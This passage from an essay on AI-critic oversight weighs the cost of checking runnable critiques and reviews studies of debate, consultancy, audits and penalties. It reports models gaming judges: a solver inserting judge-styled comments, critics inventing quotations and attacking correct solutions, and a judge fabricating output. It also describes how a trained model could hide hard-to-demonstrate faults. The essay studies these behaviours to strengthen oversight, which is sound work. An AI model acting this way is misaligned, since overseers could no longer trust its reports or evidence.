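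Subtle faults make this much worse. Suppose accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the claimed fault changes it by $\delta$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

$$n = 15.7 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. If $\sigma$ is half a percentage point and the fault is worth a full point, four runs of each are enough. If the fault is worth only half a point, the team needs 16 of each, or 32 in all. Halving the size of the effect quadruples the bill, while a program that crashes on a certain input costs the same to check however small the mistake in its code.

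Expensive runs also change the order in which the checker should work. Say a rerun costs $R$ and exposes a share $r$ of bad critiques, while an expert's judgement of relevance costs $J$ and exposes a share $j$ of them. If nearly all the critiques are bad and the two screens catch bad critiques independently, running first is cheaper when

$$\frac{R}{r} < \frac{J}{j}.$$

A software test may cost five cents to run, compared with $20 for 12 minutes of an expert's time. If the test and the expert each reject 40% of the critiques they check, running the test first costs about $12 per critique on average, and having the expert judge first costs about $20. If the test is instead a $4,600 training run, judging first costs about $2,780 and running first about $4,610. Someone checking an experiment should therefore start by asking whether the result would matter if it were true. For example, if the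 team's evaluation code already removes repeated items, a few minutes of reading can make the training run unnecessary.

The team can often try quicker checks before a full rerun. It can count the overlapping items or score the existing model on the other 1,688, neither of which requires training. It can also train a smaller model on part of the data, but this gives weaker evidence. A small model may memorise less than a large one, so a clean result wouldn't rule out memorisation in the original experiment. Under the rule Yue and colleagues use in FactReview, such a run would not even count as evidence about the original claim, because it evaluates a different model.

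Expert time is harder to replace. When a rerun does not match the critique, someone has to work out whether the critic was wrong, the random seed caused the difference, or the team had not recorded a setting. A half-point drop in accuracy leaves no crash trace, so this person must know the method well enough to tell which differences between runs are harmless. Few people know it that well, and they are often the ones who ran the original experiment.

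These costs also make false critiques more harmful. A critic can write a plausible objection to an experiment for a few cents, but the team may have to spend thousands of dollars to refute it. It took a stream of false reports to wear down the curl software team, but one persistent critic could use up a small research group's computing budget with a handful. The group could require the critic to produce its evidence in a harness that records every run, so that whoever operates the critic pays for the first runs. If the group trusts that record, it can use its own GPU time for control runs instead of repeating the critic's experiments.

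Catching a fault in an experiment takes the least work before the experiment runs. Trębacz and colleagues report that an automatic reviewer checks the code of engineers at OpenAI and has protected high-value experiments, though they don't say how many or what a failed run would have cost. At that stage, checking the data-overlap critique takes only the two data files and a script that runs in seconds. If the team removes the 312 items before training, nobody has to measure how much they would have changed the accuracy.

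## What this means for oversight that relies on AI critics

Scalable oversight uses AI critics in two main ways. In critique assistance, a critic points out faults and a person decides whether they are real. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Both methods assume that checking a critic's evidence is easier than judging the work unaided. For executable critiques, this holds only under two conditions:

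- False evidence has to be harder to produce than to expose.
- Critics have to be able to show true faults within the checker's budget of time and money.

If the first condition fails, checkers accept faults that don't exist. If the second fails, real faults go unreported.

People who check software reports by hand probably don't meet the first condition. A 20-minute check costs $20 at the hourly rate assumed earlier. Plain Claude Code cost Zhao and colleagues an average of $2.42 per bug report and almost always delivered a PoC, whether or not the bug existed. The Claude version of AnyPoC rejected most of the false reports for about $5 each. Automation can therefore close much of the cost gap, but checking a report still cost about twice as much as having plain Claude Code produce evidence for it.

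### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge weaker than itself. Strong models attempted 976 programming-contest problems or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In a debate, a second copy of the strong model first agreed or disagreed with the solution, and then both copies argued for their views. In the comparison, called consultancy, only the model that wrote the solution argued. The judge always saw the problem and the whole solution.

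Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, let $P$ be the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right, and $R$ the share of correct solutions that the judge recognised. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had done its own checking, based on a review of transcripts with correct verdicts.

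| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

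Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no measurable difference to the last two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. The size of the gain is less certain, because a simpler judge prompt cut the third result from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to verify. The two unsuccessful judges tended to summarise the critique instead of verifying it, but their critics were also no better than they were, and five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. The three successful judges scored within three points of their critic's own macro-F1. A judge that adopted the critic's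 opinion without checking it would have scored about the same, so these results don't show how well verification protects against a critic that has learned to deceive.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Given only the solution and that message, the three successful judges reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Adding a second independent consultant did not make consultancy as effective as debate on the programming problems.

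Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, describe a critique that the judge verified and one that it did not. The first concerned a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes had to add up to $s$. The root's subtree contains all $n$ nodes and each of the others contains at least one, so the sum can't be smaller than

$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1.$$

The strong model's program checked only whether $s$ was smaller than $n$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic supplied the correct bound and a failing case, the judge derived the bound itself, traced an input such as $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

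In the second case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program treated zero as a special case, and it rejected the objection with high confidence. The program had no such special case and would have printed 4, so the judge had in effect fabricated an output. The main advantage of an executable critique over a prose one is that a harness can run the program, which would have settled this dispute.

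Telling the judge to be sceptical was not a substitute for checking. The original prompt for the Qwen judge encouraged scepticism. With that prompt, the judge rejected far more correct solutions, but the number of wrong solutions it accepted did not fall by a similar amount.

An experiment with a simplified version of the word game Codenames shows which flaws in an overseer a critic can make up for. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a clue that had to point to some of six good words and away from four bad ones. A program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue. Simulated overseers, each given a known flaw, rated the clues. The negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words. The biased one considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. In some runs, a critic named bad words that it predicted the program would guess too early,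 and the overseer checked only those claims.

| Overseer | Accuracy without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 43% | 91% |
| Negligent, clue model rewarded for misleading it | 25% | 91% |
| Biased | 41% | 72% |
| Biased, clue model rewarded for misleading it | 22% | 65% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because an overseer without a critic had to give a score, while one with a critic only had to accept or reject. Still, the critic made negligence harmless, as the design guaranteed, but not bias. A critic can point out something a checker missed, but it can't help if the checker then misjudges it. Someone who takes every failed test as proof makes this kind of misjudgment. The experiment also didn't test dishonest critics, because only the clue model was rewarded for misleading the overseer.

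### Why a genuine quotation can mislead

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a program to check part of the evidence. Two models that had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story. Whenever a debater quoted it, a tool searched for the exact words and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. In the comparison condition, a single consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge asked questions.

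| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because Khan and colleagues forced half the consultants to defend a wrong answer. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues let their consultants defend their own answers.

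Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and having a model pick the one most likely to convince. Model judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the debaters improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. A checker who receives an executable critique from a single critic is in much the same position as a judge with a consultant. Selecting critics for how well they convince people is therefore risky unless someone argues the other side. The experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which trained models misled people, also suggest this risk.

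The tool proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they support the answer. Suppose the question is who damaged a spaceship, and a debater quotes the captain as saying "I never touched the controls". The quotation is genuine, but three pages later the captain admits to lying. A judge who hasn't read the story can't know this unless the other debater quotes the confession.

A captured test failure has the same limitation. In the data-overlap example, the harness can confirm that the script found 312 test items in the training data, and the critic can quote the team's files correctly. But if the critic leaves out the line of code that drops repeated items before the team computes its accuracy, the checker may reach the wrong conclusion from real evidence. An opposing critic could find and quote that line. Without an opposing critic, the checker has to search the code for whatever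 was left out, which is much closer to judging the work unaided.

### Settling disputed critiques

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* includes a procedure for disputes that people don't have time to examine in full. Marro and colleagues had eight models each write and answer one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. They discarded a question if another model refuted the answer given with it or showed that the question was badly posed. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question could accept or object to each answer.

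If the author objected, the two models debated the objection for up to five turns each, and either could concede. The other six models then voted. If the vote wasn't unanimous, human experts with master's degrees or doctorates decided, with access to the debate. Authors objected to about 620 answers. The panel unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, which left 44 (7%) for people. People spent about 90 hours on this work. If that covers all 186 claims they judged, including those from preliminary experiments, each took about half an hour.

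Two of the voting rules would matter for executable critiques. Under the first, a critic loses if the answer is wrong for a reason other than the one it named. This closes a gap in the formal definition, where the check does not take the claim as an input. Under the second, a critic that makes several objections wins if one of them is right, so it can add false objections to a true one without penalty, unless there are so many that the judges reject the whole critique.

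One result supports the assumption that checking is easier than solving. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts on other models' answers matched those of GPT-5.4, which were used as the ground truth. The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the verdicts were easy. Marro and colleagues also found that the ranking of the models hardly changed when weak models replaced the human experts. This is a weak test because people had decided only about 60 claims in the main experiment, while the ranking drew on 1,897 outcomes.

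People see only the claims on which the panel splits, so the procedure relies on the judges not all making the same mistake. Models often share mistakes, as Iyengar found with judges of mathematics. Marro and colleagues did not train the critics to persuade the panel. If they had, some of the 566 unanimous decisions might have rewarded a trick that worked on all six judges.

A wrong answer may also survive because no critic found its error. Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question, and GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Between the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. This may mean that few errors remained, or that these models made the same errors, which would leave their answers compatible.

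Mathematics suits this procedure because a counterexample or a faulty step is usually short. If the dispute were about a training run, the models could debate for five turns and neither could show what would happen with another random seed. The harness would need to run the experiment and have the budget for it.

### Faults that are hard to demonstrate

Strictly requiring runnable evidence creates the opposite risk, that real faults go unreported because they are hard to demonstrate. A team that relied on AnyPoC with Claude Code would have received no valid evidence for 34 of the 96 real bugs, including 28 whose reports the system rejected outright.

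A missing PoC is still some evidence against a claim. The Claude version rejected 82 of the 96 false reports, so a rejection was about a third as likely for a true report as for a false one:

$$\frac{28/96}{82/96} \approx 0.34.$$

A claim that had a 20% chance of being true still has about an 8% chance after AnyPoC rejects it. The checker can ignore that chance if the claim concerns a spelling mistake in an error message, but it is far too high to ignore if the claim would invalidate a year of results.

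Whether a critic can demonstrate a fault also depends on the information it has. To test the notes that the system collects about each project, Zhao and colleagues reran the Claude version on the 96 true reports with the analyser switched off. It produced valid PoCs for 65 reports with the notes and 56 without them. Twelve real bugs had a valid PoC only in the run with notes, and three only in the run without. The choice of model also matters. The Codex version rejected more true reports, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its analyser discarding more reports before anything runs.

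Even if a critic could demonstrate every fault it suspected, a lack of PoCs would not show that the work is sound, because the critic may have missed some faults. Zhao and colleagues state that they don't try to prove that a program has no bugs.

Requiring runnable evidence also hides some kinds of fault more than others. Suppose a research project has ten faults that a critic can demonstrate 80% of the time, such as crashes and duplicated data, and ten that it can demonstrate only 10% of the time, such as unfair comparisons. If only runnable evidence counts, the team hears about roughly eight of the first kind and one of the second, and may conclude that its comparisons are mostly fair. After the team fixes those nine, eleven faults remain, nine of which are hard to demonstrate.

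Training can increase this imbalance. A critic rewarded only for an accepted PoC will learn to look for crashes. If developers train a model to do research and penalise only the faults that critics demonstrate, the model gains nothing by avoiding other faults. It may even learn to replace a fault that a script can find, such as a data overlap, with one that is harder to demonstrate, such as choosing a test set that favours its method.

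Marro and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their critics may object that nobody can check an answer within the budget, provided they name a specific gap, such as an important claim without a justification. If the judges uphold the objection, the answer counts as a failure. If a team tried twenty versions of its method and reported only the best, a critic can't show the other nineteen, but it can show that the report doesn't say how many versions the team tried. A checker can confirm this in a minute, and the team then has to supply the record. The remedy fails if the team falsely states that it tried only one version, because the critic then has no gap to point to.

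### Opposing critics, audits and separate standards

One proposed safeguard is a second critic that challenges the first critic's evidence. In the data-overlap example, the second critic could print the 312 matches and show that they are all empty strings. The checker then has to confirm only that the matches are empty, instead of reading the whole script.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on training models against each other in this way, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the model they trained also learned to argue against each solution as a critic. The solver's reward was its share $r$ of the judge's votes, and the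 critic's was $1-r$.

Without a critic, the solver learned to win votes with tricks such as inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a team without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

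But a critic rewarded for winning also learns to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. It also learned to attack correct solutions, even though one version of its prompt told it to confirm them. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing more. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues also ended with a critic that exploited the judge through spurious objections.

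Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing, but they had not trained their critics to win. A reply therefore seems most useful when the critic has learned to mislead and the judge is too weak to notice. Invented quotations take less effort to catch, because a program can search the solution for the quoted words, as the tool used by Khan and colleagues did with the story.

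A second critic assigned to oppose the first would have the same incentive to game its evidence. If it is rewarded for every critique it defeats, it will also attack correct critiques, perhaps with an irrelevant control run. Its evidence therefore needs the same checks as the first critic's, and the checker's total work falls only if the second critic usually narrows the dispute.

Random audits are another option. Suppose people examine a share $a$ of accepted critiques in full and recognise a share $d$ of the invented logs among them. With the same scoring as before (1 point for an accepted critique, a penalty of $L$ points for a recognised fake), and if only audits expose fakes, inventing logs stops paying when

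$$ad > \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

If the penalty is 4 points and audits detect 80% of invented logs, people have to audit more than a quarter of the critiques. At 100 critiques a week and the 37 minutes per audit assumed earlier, that takes about 15 hours a week. Raising the penalty to 19 points reduces this to about four hours.

Harsh penalties have a cost if they also apply to honest mistakes. Suppose the team keeps the penalty of 19 but still audits a quarter of the critiques, and penalises every false claim its audits expose. If true claims always pass, a critic that thinks its objection has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

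$$1 - (1-p)\,ad\,(1+L) = 1 - 4(1-p)$$

points, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 75%. The critic would then keep many worthwhile doubts to itself. The team should therefore penalise fabricated logs more heavily than false claims. The harness's record often shows that a log is fabricated without anyone having to decide whether the claimed fault exists.

Audits also help when the critic can't learn from penalties, because auditing measures how often it fabricates evidence. If 60 random audits find no invented logs, the true share of critiques containing them is probably below about 5%, provided the auditors recognise every fake. They may miss some, especially if they have the same weaknesses as the checkers. The team can test this by secretly adding critiques with invented logs or irrelevant failures and counting how many the auditors catch.

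Neither opposing critics nor audits help with real faults that no script can show. For these, the team needs separate standards of evidence.

| Kind of fault | What the critic has to supply | What the checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or wrong output | A captured run, with a control run where possible | Whether ordinary use can cause it |
| Faulty data | The affected items and where they are | Whether they change a reported result |
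| Statistical flaw | A calculation from the team's own figures | Whether the conclusion needs more data |
| Missing record | The result that nobody can check without it | Whether the team has to supply it |
| Poor design choice | A short argument that names the likely harm | Whether the choice suits the purpose |

A critic that can't make a program crash could game the weaker standards by calling the same suspicion a design problem and submitting an argument instead. The critic therefore shouldn't choose the category, and an argument shouldn't earn the same reward as a demonstrated fault. The team can also limit the time it spends on arguments. A checker who reserves two of ten weekly hours for them can review only six at 20 minutes each, but that is still more than under a rule that accepts only runnable evidence, which would exclude them all.
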